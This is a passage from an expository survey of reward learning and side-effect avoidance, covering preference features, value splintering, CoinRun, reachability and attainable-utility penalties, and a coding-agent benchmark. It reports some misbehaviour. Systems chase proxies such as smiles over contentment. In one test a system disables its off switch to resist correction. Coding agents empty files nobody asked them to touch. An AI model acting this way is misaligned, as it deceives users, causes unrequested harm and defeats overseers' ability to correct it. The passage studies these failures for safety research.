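None of these methods can distinguish an endorsed feature from a disowned influence, because both affect choices, so somebody has to look at the feature and decide. Movva and colleagues did this for the LMArena refusals. They took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and reversed the votes so that the refusal won. They then trained one reward model on the original votes and another on the altered ones. On a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the first model scored 8.9 per cent and the second 46.2 per cent. The researchers report this gain as 37 per cent, meaning percentage points. Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics, did not measurably fall.

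The experiment shows that finding a feature makes it possible to remove its influence precisely, but not that the voters wanted it removed. The researchers called the votes misaligned after reading examples and did not ask the voters whether they agreed. The benchmark can't settle the question either, because its designers decided which replies count as safe.

There is a good case for overruling the voters here, because someone who votes for instructions to commit a crime doesn't bear the harm to the victim. The reason for ignoring flattery is different. A person swayed by flattery may herself say that it shouldn't count, whereas a voter who dislikes refusals may stand by her vote. The researchers also treated a preference for sexual content as unsafe, and more voters might reasonably dispute that. Overruling votes matters beyond training, because LMArena also uses them to rank models. When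 the researchers reversed the same kind of votes in the ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale.

Giving each person their own weights avoids some of these conflicts. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Fitting the weight for this one preference to each person slightly improved predictions of their choices. Movva and colleagues recommend this for low-risk features such as formatting but warn against it for politics, where it could create echo chambers. Developers still decide which of a person's preferences the system may satisfy.

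He and colleagues leave more of the decision to existing data. They count a behaviour as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice disagrees with a human label and the explanation passes both editing tests. GPT-5.5, a language model, then filters the candidates. The method catches cases where a reward model has departed from people's choices, but it will tend to miss biases that people share. If labellers and the reward model both reward flattery, their choices agree and the method doesn't flag it. It would also tend to miss LMArena voters' dislike of refusals if the reward model had learned it faithfully.

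Researchers could check endorsement directly by showing people the features found in their own choices and asking whether each should count. This would combine discovery with the feature queries described earlier. A voter who learns that she tends to vote against refusals could say that she dislikes needless ones but accepts those that prevent harm. Her answer would also correct the feature's name, because "refusals" was too broad.

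### When several signals agree

Instead of asking people, analysts could compare several kinds of behaviour, since a distortion in one may be absent from the others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, worked out when this is justified. In their example, a website infers that someone prefers jazz. A model of her purchases may trace this to the prices she pays, while a profile written by a language model may trace it to the tone of her ratings. Each explanation may describe how the signal came about but reveal little about her taste.

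For each feature, the researchers treat what a signal shows as the feature's true influence on the preference, multiplied by a scale, plus a distortion:

measured influence = scale × true influence + distortion

Suppose the scales are known and three signals, after adjustment, give estimates of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2 for a feature's influence. If at most one signal is distorted, the true value must be 0.4, which is also the median. If two may be distorted, the true value could be −0.2, because the two matching signals could share the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues prove that the median recovers the true value whenever a strict majority of signals are undistorted. Without that majority, such as when only two of four signals are undistorted, no method can guarantee the right answer against arbitrary distortions.

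Most of the signals can agree and still be distorted. At the help desk, flattery might raise happy clicks, smiles and repeat calls together. Flattery would then appear to matter on all three measures, and the analyst would need other evidence to tell whether they reflected contentment or a shared distortion.

Real signals rarely match exactly, so the analyst also has to state how far an undistorted signal may be from the true influence. The method then finds every value compatible with that margin and with the assumed number of distorted signals. With readings of 0.40, 0.44 and −0.20, a margin of 0.05 and at most one distorted signal, the true influence lies between 0.39 and 0.45, so the analyst can report that it is positive. With a margin of 0.5, the range is −0.10 to 0.90, which includes zero, so she should not report a direction. If no value fits, at least one of her assumptions is wrong.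 If she can justify assuming that most signals are undistorted but cannot justify their scales, she can use the median to report the influence's direction but not its size.

In simulations with correct assumptions, the range always contained the true value and the method never reported a wrong direction. When the researchers halved the margin in one set of tests, the range contained the true value only 12 to 23 per cent of the time.

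They also tried the method on Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl records, using 1,000 test customers and four genres of music. One signal was whether a customer went on to engage with a genre. The other two were profiles that two language models wrote from the same purchase history. The method abstained on 98.5 to 100 per cent of the feature influences it examined. Both profiles drew on the same history, so they could easily share a distortion, which would leave only one sound signal out of three.

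The median of the three signals matched a model of customers' later ratings better than behaviour alone did. It disagreed with that model about the direction of an influence 31 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 42 per cent for behaviour alone. But the model was a poor standard because, on a common measure, it was less accurate than always guessing the average rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the median agrees better with their fitted model, not that it recovers what customers prefer.

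## Keeping rival readings until a case separates them

A system that is already running a help desk has to act, whereas an analyst who cannot tell whether several signals share a distortion can decline to report an answer. But the system can still put off deciding what its labelled examples meant. Each reward function that fits those examples is one reading of them. Armstrong favours having the system keep several readings at once, choose actions that do reasonably well on all of them, and ask people only when it meets a case where the readings conflict.

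The argument for waiting is that an early choice gains nothing. As long as smiles and contentment occur together, a system that produces one also produces the other, whichever it is aiming at. When one occurs without the other, a system that chose early may have chosen the smile. If such cases are rare, a system that waits will seldom need help. For example, if smiles and contentment match in 990 of 1,000 calls, it needs help with at most 10, and one clear answer may settle the rest.

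People may also find it easier to judge a specific case than to say whether smiles matter in general. If a caller smiled politely and hung up in despair, they can say whether the call went well without having a word for what was missing.

### When a concept splinters

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, his colleague at the company Aligned AI, use the term model splintering for when features or concepts that work in one model of the world stop working in another. If a goal depends on those features, they call it value splintering or reward splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new model, and value extrapolation means doing this for a goal.

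Some concepts have one obvious successor. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave the example of energy, which changed with the theory of relativity but remained clearly continuous with the older idea. Temperature has at least two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. A system told to keep people warm could follow either, and the two would conflict when someone had a fever.

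A feature can splinter before the reward does. Once Armstrong's system detects smiles as well as clicks, it has two readings of its reward, but in all the cases it has seen, raising one raises the other. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, the reward splinters only when the system encounters several cases with a smile and no happy click, or the reverse. The system can therefore start keeping both readings as soon as it detects smiles, and wait to ask about them until such cases appear.

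A system's own actions can also separate features that went together in training. For example, its goal might include enforcing the law. The law is fixed during training, so nobody has to distinguish its content from its enforcement. But a powerful system might be able to achieve perfect enforcement by having hard-to-enforce laws repealed. Armstrong suggests extra caution when the system itself can separate the features.

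Learning a new feature can reunite two readings that had split, rather than adding more. Armstrong imagines a system that is both a police officer and a social worker. In some of its examples it earned a reward for making people happy, and in others for enforcing the law, but no example involved both. When it has to arrest someone who would much rather stay free, the examples don't settle which reward applies. The system then develops a feature for its programmers' approval and finds that they approved of both happiness and enforcement. A reward based on approval fits the old examples and also gives an answer about the arrest. That answer may be wrong, since approval is open to flattery, as the happy click was.

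### Measuring the disagreement

To know when to stop and ask, a system needs a measure of how much its readings conflict. Armstrong proposes this one:

gap = Σ f(r) × m(r) − m(Σ f(r) × r)

Here r is a reading, f(r) is the weight the system gives it, and m returns the highest expected score any plan can reach on a given reward function. The gap is therefore the weighted average of the best scores for each reading, minus the best score for the weighted mixture of all the readings.

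Suppose the help desk has three possible plans and two readings, each with a weight of one half.

| Plan | Score if smiles count | Score if contentment counts | Score on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best score on each reading is 10, so the average of the best scores is 10. The best plan on the mixture is C, which scores 6, so the gap is 10 − 6 = 4. If a fourth plan scored 10 on both readings, the gap would be 0 and the system would not need to ask anything. The gap can't be negative, because no plan can score higher on a reading than that reading's best plan. When the gap passes some threshold, the system concludes that its reward has splintered badly enough to matter.

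The weights come from a second formula, f(r) = exp(−distance − complexity). The distance is how far the reading departs from the labels, and the complexity is how much it takes to express. Armstrong doesn't scale these weights to add up to 1. If both weights were 1, the same three plans would give a gap of 20 − 12 = 8, so a fixed threshold makes sense only if someone scales the weights first.

The preference for simple readings causes a more serious problem. Suppose both readings fit the labels perfectly, but contentment takes 3 more units of complexity to express than a smile. After scaling, the weights are about 0.95 for smiles and 0.05 for contentment. Plan A now scores best on the mixture, at about 9.5, and the gap falls to about 0.5. A system with a threshold of 1 would not flag the conflict and would carry out Plan A, which leaves nobody content. The measure detects conflict only between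 readings that already have substantial weight, and simplicity is a poor guide to what people care about.

### Acting before anyone has answered

Answers may take time, and some questions have no agreed answer, so the system needs a way to act on several readings at once. Averaging them is risky because a very high score on one reading can make up for a very low score on another. A plan that scored 20 for smiles and 1 for contentment would average 10.5 and beat plan C. Armstrong suggests using a combined score that penalises a low score on any reading, such as a smoothed minimum or the sum of the scores' logarithms. With natural logarithms, plan C gets 3.6 and the lopsided plan gets 3.0.

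In the AXRP interview he compared this with how people handle values they can't put on one scale. Most people have no fixed answer to how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. But because people tend to value each additional unit of something less, nearly all the answers they might give lead to a world with both art and living people.

Hedging between readings achieves less than acting on the right one, as the earlier example of smiles and contentment shows. There, a maximiser spent all 100 units of its effort on empty smiles, which took 1 unit each, because making someone content, which also produced a smile, took 10. A system that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two scores would spend about 56 units on contentment, enough for five people, and the other 44 on empty smiles. That is much better than making no one content, but a system that knew the right reading would have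 made ten people content.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a stricter kind of caution. Its starting point is that a designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and checks that it works in those. The robot should therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and give it weight only for situations like those the designer considered. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in training:

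probability of the stated reward, given the intended one ∝ exp(β × intended score of the behaviour it produces in training)

As in the earlier model of people's answers, β measures reliability, in this case the designer's.

The paper's example is a robot that crosses a map to reach gold. The designer has thought about dirt and grass, the only terrain in the training maps, but some later maps contain lava. Since lava never appears in training, its intended weight doesn't affect how the robot behaves there. Every possible weight for lava therefore makes the stated reward equally likely, so the stated reward provides no evidence about lava's intended weight, even if it includes a number for lava.

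The robot then plans for the worst case among the rewards that remain plausible. Suppose each dirt square scores −1, and the stated reward gives lava a weight of 0 because the designer never thought about it. A direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. Under the stated reward, the direct route is better, at −4 against −10. But if lava's weight could be −10, 0 or 10, the direct route could score as little as −24, while the detour scores −10 whatever the weight, so the robot takes the detour. In simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava, while robots that followed the stated reward as written walked through it.

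The robot would have made the same detour around a new kind of harmless paving, because it avoids whatever was absent from training. Outside a laboratory, almost every situation contains something new, so a system this cautious might be safe only because it did very little. Armstrong would limit caution to cases where the readings imply different actions. The other remedy is to ask people. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann et al., 2018) extends the method by having designers compare candidate reward functions, and other researchers have the system ask which features it may change.

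### Training classifiers to disagree

All of this assumes that the system already has the rival readings, but ordinary training produces only one. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, because they share an inductive bias and tend to learn the same easy feature. This can be dangerous in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

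*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to produce rival readings on purpose. In its example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so sorting by animal and sorting by background both fit the labels. The method trains a network that splits at the end into two or more "heads", each giving its own answer. Every head has to get the labelled pictures right. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, including some cows on sand and camels on grass. On these, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, where knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's.

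Independence between heads works better here than complete disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer on new pictures would be using the same feature in reverse. If the new pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, a head that goes by the animal and a head that goes by the background agree on half of them, as two independent yes-or-no answers would.

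People then choose between the heads. The system finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and people label them. A single picture of a cow on sand may be enough. Alternatively, a tool can highlight the part of each original training picture that each head relies on, so people can pick the right head without adding any labels.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of birds, training only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They measured accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Two ordinary networks trained separately scored 34.8 per cent, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0 per cent. The heads trained to disagree scored 82.4 per cent, which suggests that the labels helped only when there was a good reading to choose. With four labels from the new setting, the method also outperformed two others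 that used 128.

It did less well on a set of celebrity portraits in which the accompanying feature only partly matched the label. Lee and colleagues report 55 per cent accuracy on the group where it did worst. An older method reached 81 per cent when its developers could use labels for the accompanying feature to adjust its settings, but only 41 per cent without them.

### CoinRun

Armstrong's company applied the same idea to a system that acts, using CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 with the coin in a random place.

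Their method gave the agent no rewards in the new levels. The agent explored 50 of them, moving mostly to the right, and saved images. An algorithm compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at two images, each scored highly by a different candidate, and pick the one that showed success. The agent trained further on the chosen reward function.

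| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two readings | 65.42% |
| Uses the reading a person chose | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right gets the coin more than half the time by bumping into it, so that rate is the best baseline for the scores. Ordinary training added less than 4 percentage points to it, probably because the agent learned to avoid monsters and lava. Averaging the readings added about 10 points without human help, and one choice between two pictures added about 16. In one level Armstrong and colleagues describe, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the new agent turned back for the coin.

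Armstrong and colleagues claim that the problem of extending a goal to new situations "is solveable", but results from one game are not enough to show this. Their best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so the misses could come from an imperfect reading of the reward or from the difficulty of the game. The algorithm was proprietary, and they do not explain how it found the two readings.

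### How often the readings come apart

A later paper from some of the same researchers, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), does describe the algorithm, in a version for images and text. It starts from a weakness in the earlier methods. If only one new picture in ten shows an animal on the wrong background, the animal rule and the background rule should agree on the other nine. Training the heads to be independent forces them to disagree about ordinary cows on grass, which spoils both rules.

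Their method trains the heads to disagree only on the cases where they already differ most. The developers set the minimum share of unlabelled cases that must separate the readings. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10 per cent, the method finds the 50 pictures that the first head is most likely to label "cow" and the second "camel", and the 50 that they are most likely to label the opposite way. Training widens the difference between the heads' predictions on these 100 pictures and ignores the rest. The method repeats the selection as the heads change, so a slight initial difference can grow into two distinct rules.

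The researchers tested this on six datasets, varying the share of unlabelled cases on which the readings disagreed. The independence method did best when the share was half. The new method, with its minimum set at 10 per cent, beat the others when the true share was also 10 per cent, but got worse as the share rose. With the minimum at 50 per cent, it beat them at shares of half or more and did badly below that. Developers therefore still have to judge how often the readings will disagree, although Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate this from unlabelled data.

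They also tried a benchmark closer to the problem of clicks and contentment. It tests whether a system can tell real success from measurement tampering, which is making a measurement look good without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The new method was competitive with existing ones, even without using the possibly false measurements that some of them used.

Other researchers have found these methods fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data) found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. Which algorithm was best depended on the unlabelled data, and training more heads did not solve the problem. Inductive bias still affected which rival readings a network could find. A more recent method, *DIVERSE*,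 avoids retraining by searching for adjustments to a finished network that keep its accuracy but change its individual predictions. Finding rivals this way takes less computation, but it doesn't ensure that any of them matches something people care about.

### Aiming questions at what the examples left open

If a robot already has a list of features, its rival readings are different sets of weights on those features. Merker and colleagues use this to decide what to ask. In one of their examples, a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. She carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to somebody standing nearby. Her demonstrations leave the weight on that distance open, so the distance is an underspecified feature.

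The robot detects such features with a method from the group's earlier work, which measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. The method assumes that people handle a feature consistently when they are attending to it, so wide variation suggests that they weren't. A language model is then given a description of the task and picks out features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple.

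Next, the robot revises its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person handled consistently, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It discards what it had inferred about the underspecified features, because careless demonstrations can be misleading as well as incomplete. If the mug happened to pass close to the bystander several times, the robot may have concluded that the person wanted it there.

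The robot then looks for the two movements whose comparison should give it the most information about the weights. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the weight on distance to the bystander, so the two movements differ mainly in that distance. It can also tell the person this and ask her to focus on the distance.

The researchers compared the method with standard queries that started from the unrevised beliefs, using simulations of 20 combinations of tasks and underspecified features. The movements that the robot rated highest were on average 13.0 per cent better by the true reward after five questions, and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a task with two underspecified features. When the robot wrongly classed a feature as underspecified, it did worse at first because it discarded useful information and had to ask for it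 again.

When one feature was underspecified, telling the simulated person what to focus on helped early on, but performance later declined. The answers showed how the person felt about the bystander's distance but not how to balance it against the laptop's distance. Some of the 12 people in the user study noticed the same problem, and one was not sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Even so, after ten questions, both the revised beliefs and the explanations had significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other.

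That study did not test the detection step, because the researchers told the robot which features were underspecified. They also told participants the four objectives of the task, so the answers did not depend on people knowing their own preferences. The method also loses some of the benefit of waiting, because when a language model classes a feature as irrelevant, the robot largely stops asking about it, even though no case has yet shown that it doesn't matter.

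### Too many readings, or the wrong ones

In real tasks, far more than two readings fit the examples. Two readings of a yes-or-no label can disagree in two ways, but ten can disagree in 1,022, and the method of Daniels and colleagues has to consider each pattern. The number of questions people must answer is less of a problem. If every case split the remaining readings in half, ten correct answers would pick out one reading from 1,024. Deciding which splits are worth asking about is harder, as in Soares's example of a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns.

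Armstrong replies that new cases largely determine which features the system needs to distinguish. In his pictures of stacked digits, hundreds of fragments fit the labels equally well. If many of the unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the system needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit. If they combine half of one digit with half of another, different features matter. The system can ignore the difference between features that always appear together. This works as long as the unlabelled cases resemble the ones the system will encounter, but a maximiser may seek out unusual cases.

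Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a case that new data cannot settle. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. She may always want one, or she may want one only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and want a low balance from then on. Both readings fit everything she has done. Once the blockchain reaches that length, whatever is good on one reading is bad on the other, so no cautious mixture can satisfy both.

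Armstrong would ignore a reversal like this unless her words or behaviour pointed to it, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday. He also called conservative mixing "more a placeholder than a full method". Ignoring the reversal is sensible, but it depends on judging that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant to what she wants. Keeping rival readings postpones many such judgements, but the system needs some of them before it starts, or it will have too many readings to act on.

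The right reading may also be missing from the set. Suppose each cow picture also carries one photographer's watermark and each camel picture another's. Two heads might learn the background and the watermark, and neither would learn the animal. If people then label a picture of a cow on sand that carries the cow photographer's watermark, their label will match the watermark head's prediction. The system will become more confident in the watermark rule, even though the picture separated the two heads and people labelled it correctly.

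More questions might expose the mistake. If an answer contradicts every reading the system has kept, the system can conclude that its set is incomplete, stop, and look for other readings. But it asks only about cases where its readings disagree. With two readings and a yes-or-no label, one of them is always right in such a case, so no answer can contradict both. People therefore also have to label some cases where the readings agree, which the method was supposed to spare them from checking.

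## Preserving everything people have not released

A system that keeps rival readings can miss a feature that none of them contains, and it then has no reason to ask about that feature. One remedy is for the system to leave every feature of the world as it found it unless someone has said that the feature may change.

This suits the way people give instructions. Someone who asks a robot to turn off a switch can name a few things that may change on the way, such as the robot's position, but not everything she wants kept, from the vases to the neighbour's fence. If she forgets to list a permitted change, the robot takes a detour or asks her, whereas if she had to list what to protect and forgot the vase, she might lose it. She also only has to say whether the robot may dirty the carpet, not why she wants it clean or how much it matters.

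The rule covers only how the system pursues its goal. If developers tell a system to increase the number of smiles, they have released the smiles, and the rule doesn't show that smiles were the wrong goal.

### Choosing which permissions to ask for

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) turned the idea into a planning method. The robot knows that some features are free to change and others are locked. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until someone releases them. It can then look for the best plan that changes only free features. That plan may be very slow, so the robot also works out which permissions would be most useful.

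Suppose the robot has four ways to reach the switch. The carpet is clean, the door is closed, and the box may hold something fragile.

| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 4 |
| Through the door, pushing the box aside | Door and box | 7 |
| Through the door, walking round the box | Door | 10 |
| The long way round | Nothing | 16 |

Without any permissions, the robot has to take the long way round. To find out which unknown features matter, it first plans as though it could change all of them, and the best route crosses the carpet. With the carpet locked, the best route moves the box. With the box locked too, it goes round the box, and with the door locked as well, it is the long way round. The carpet, the box and the door are relevant because each changes on the best route under some set of answers. If the building has a window that no best route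 would open, the robot never asks about it.

Planning for every combination of 20 unknown features would take more than a million plans. The method builds up the set of relevant features as it goes and skips combinations whose best plan it already has. In the researchers' example with four relevant features, it needed plans for only 5 of the 16 combinations.

Suppose the person will answer one question about two features. For each pair of features, the robot finds the case in which it would lose the most by asking about that pair instead of a better one. It then asks about the pair with the smallest worst-case loss. This question is called the minimax-regret query.

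| Pair in the question | Worst case | Minutes after this question | Minutes after the best question | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Carpet locked, door and box free | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Carpet locked, door and box free | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Door and box | Carpet free, door locked | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. If it could ask about only one feature, it would choose the carpet, because its worst-case loss would then be 6 minutes, compared with 12 if it asked about the door or the box. Permission to move the box is useless on its own, because the box is behind the door.

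The researchers tested the method on 1,500 simulated floors, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler method builds the question in steps, each time adding the features that seem most useful at that point. It did nearly as well when the question covered few features, but did worse on longer questions. A badly chosen question leaves the robot with a slower route but doesn't make it less safe, because the robot still changes only what people have released. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, deals with robots that have no safe route at the start. The aim is to find one, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

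The method needs a complete list of features and an exact model of how each action changes them. If the cat isn't on the list, the robot can open a door with permission, leave it open and let the cat out. The person may have assumed that the robot would close the door. Zhang and his co-authors suggest another kind of permission for such cases, under which the robot may change a feature as long as it restores the feature by the end.

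### Penalising lost options

Other researchers have tried to protect what matters without naming any features. Their idea is that serious damage usually makes some future states of the world impossible, so a system can measure how many options its actions remove. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the score for the task:

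total score = task score − β × penalty

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states of the world, and R(x, s) measures how easily the system can get from state x to state s. The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the system had done nothing. β sets the weight of the penalty. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the system can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. If every state is reachable from the baseline, the penalty is the share of states the system has put out of reach.

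Suppose the world consists of three vases, each intact or broken, which gives eight states. While all three are intact, the system can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. If β is 10, the system loses 5 points. Without being told anything about vases or eggs, it won't break a vase for a shortcut worth 1 point, but it will break eggs for an omelette worth 50.

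An older measure depends only on whether the system can return to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over states only partly corrects this. In the example, breaking a second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875. With a hundred such vases, the first would account for half of the maximum penalty and the other 99 together for the other half, which is hardly how people would value them.

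The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is the starting state, a system has a reason to stop people from changing things. In one simulated game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the system takes the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the system never acted, the system can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In another game, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the rescue.

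Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, then following both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in all three of their main games. But someone still has to define "doing nothing". In their example, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car isn't penalised, because the baseline is a crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving.

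### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a wrong goal once they notice it. The correction is useless if the system has already destroyed what the right goal needed. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of auxiliary goals and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

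penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

total score = task score − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ is the highest score the system could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing for a step. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the system could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If pushing a box into a corner would change these scores to 4, 10 and 13, the penalty is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Dividing by 30 gives 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the push lowers the system's reward by about 0.2 points.

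The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a system can gain by resisting correction. For example, a system about to be switched off can disable the switch and keep abilities it would otherwise lose. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In a test of five small games, the full method avoided the side effect every time, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch.

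The auxiliary goals in these games were random, and in one game as few as five were enough to keep the system from pushing a crate into a corner. This supports the researchers' claim that very different goals often depend on the same conditions, so protecting some tends to protect others. But the method is sensitive to λ. When λ was above 1, the system never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward of 1.

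Neither method requires anyone to name features, but both rely on a model whose states differ in the ways people care about. Suppose a help-desk system's model doesn't record the caller's contentment. Two calls that differ only in contentment are then the same state, and neither penalty changes when a caller hangs up miserable. The random goals don't help, because each one scores only the states the model already has.

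The methods also measure what the system can do, which may differ from what people can do. A robot that pockets the only key to a room can still open the room and put the key back. The simplest version of relative reachability therefore does not penalise the robot, even though it has locked everyone else out.

The proposed improvements reintroduce human judgements about features. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. For complicated settings, Turner and colleagues suggest auxiliary goals related to the task, such as handling vases or cleaning, and whoever chooses those goals also chooses which changes count.

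### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Doing nothing is usually a safe baseline because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use such evidence to work out what people want kept. For each possible set of feature weights, their method adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state:

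probability of the present state = Σ probability of each past that ends in it

The method assumes that people usually act in ways that score well on their own weights, and picks the weights that best explain the present state, with some preference for small ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate the idea with a clean carpet beside a paved path. If people who didn't mind dirtying the carpet walked on it half the time, the chance of it still being clean after ten crossings would be 1 in 1,024. If they were avoiding it, one would expect it to be clean. After only one crossing, a clean carpet would be weak evidence that they were avoiding it.

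Shah and colleagues also wanted to allow side effects that people welcome. In one simulation, a toy train uses up batteries, and the supply cannot be replenished. The robot finds the train running and one battery missing. Its only instruction is to reach a door, but it infers that Alice, who lives there, wants the train to run, and it puts in the last battery. Relative reachability and a penalty on any change to the features both failed this test because they penalised using the battery.

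The robot behaved correctly but had wrongly learned to give batteries a negative weight, as though Alice wanted to get rid of them. It did so because using up batteries and keeping the train running had occurred together. This is the same mistake as rewarding smiles instead of contentment. If the train later ran on mains power, a robot with these weights might throw the batteries away.

In another simulation, the robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a reason to walk near it, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it spared the vase, because she would have passed close by from some of the possible starting points.

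The researchers specified the features by hand and gave the robot a full model of how its world worked. The robot also needed an estimate of how long Alice had been acting there, and if the estimate was too short, it learned little. More fundamentally, people care about some things they never arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there. The robot also attributes choices to people that they may not have made. The carpet might be clean only because the landlord forbids anyone to walk on it.

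### Choosing where and how to ask

More recent work combines penalties with questions. In Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot chooses both which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request. A person might approve or reject an action, correct it, say how serious the damage would be, or demonstrate something safer. Corrections tell the robot more than approvals do, but take more effort from the person.

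The robot groups situations by their features, such as whether there is a vase and whether it stands on carpet. It asks more questions in groups where the last answers differed most from its predictions. It chooses which kind of answer to ask for based on how much it has learned from each kind, how much effort each takes and how likely the person is to respond. It then learns to predict whether an action will cause no damage, mild damage or severe damage, which carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

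The researchers tried this in four simulations, including a street, a room of vases and the Atari game Freeway. The robot caused about as little damage as the best of the other methods, or less, but it was slower when some damage was unavoidable. In the vase room, it took 63 units of time on average to reach the goal, against 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. A robot that knew all the penalties in advance took 54, so most of the extra time came from avoiding damage, and the rest from imperfect learning.

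The answers came from simulations or existing recordings, and Anand and Saisubramanian assumed they were always accurate, so the results don't show how well people would answer. The researchers also chose the features for the robot. Unlike the robot that plans with locked features, this one starts by assuming that every action is harmless, so nothing stops it from causing a kind of damage that its questions miss.

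### What current agents change without being asked

Language-model agents can now edit files, change settings and send messages, so they face this problem in ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could complete a task without damaging anything else. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the first file, which the user did not ask it to change. The merged file is correct, so the user may not notice the loss.

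Four advanced agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37.0 per cent without causing the harm the test was designed to detect. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7 per cent without causing that harm.

These rates do not measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers had language models reword 200 ordinary tasks until weaker agents caused harm. They kept the 150 of 1,046 such cases that language models rated most valid. When people checked 25 of the 150, they accepted 84 per cent as realistic requests with a real, unwanted harm and a working test for it. The tests could still have missed other harm, because each checked for only one kind of damage and only for lasting changes. The results show that when a request's wording makes damage likely, advanced agents often fail to protect things the user did not mention.

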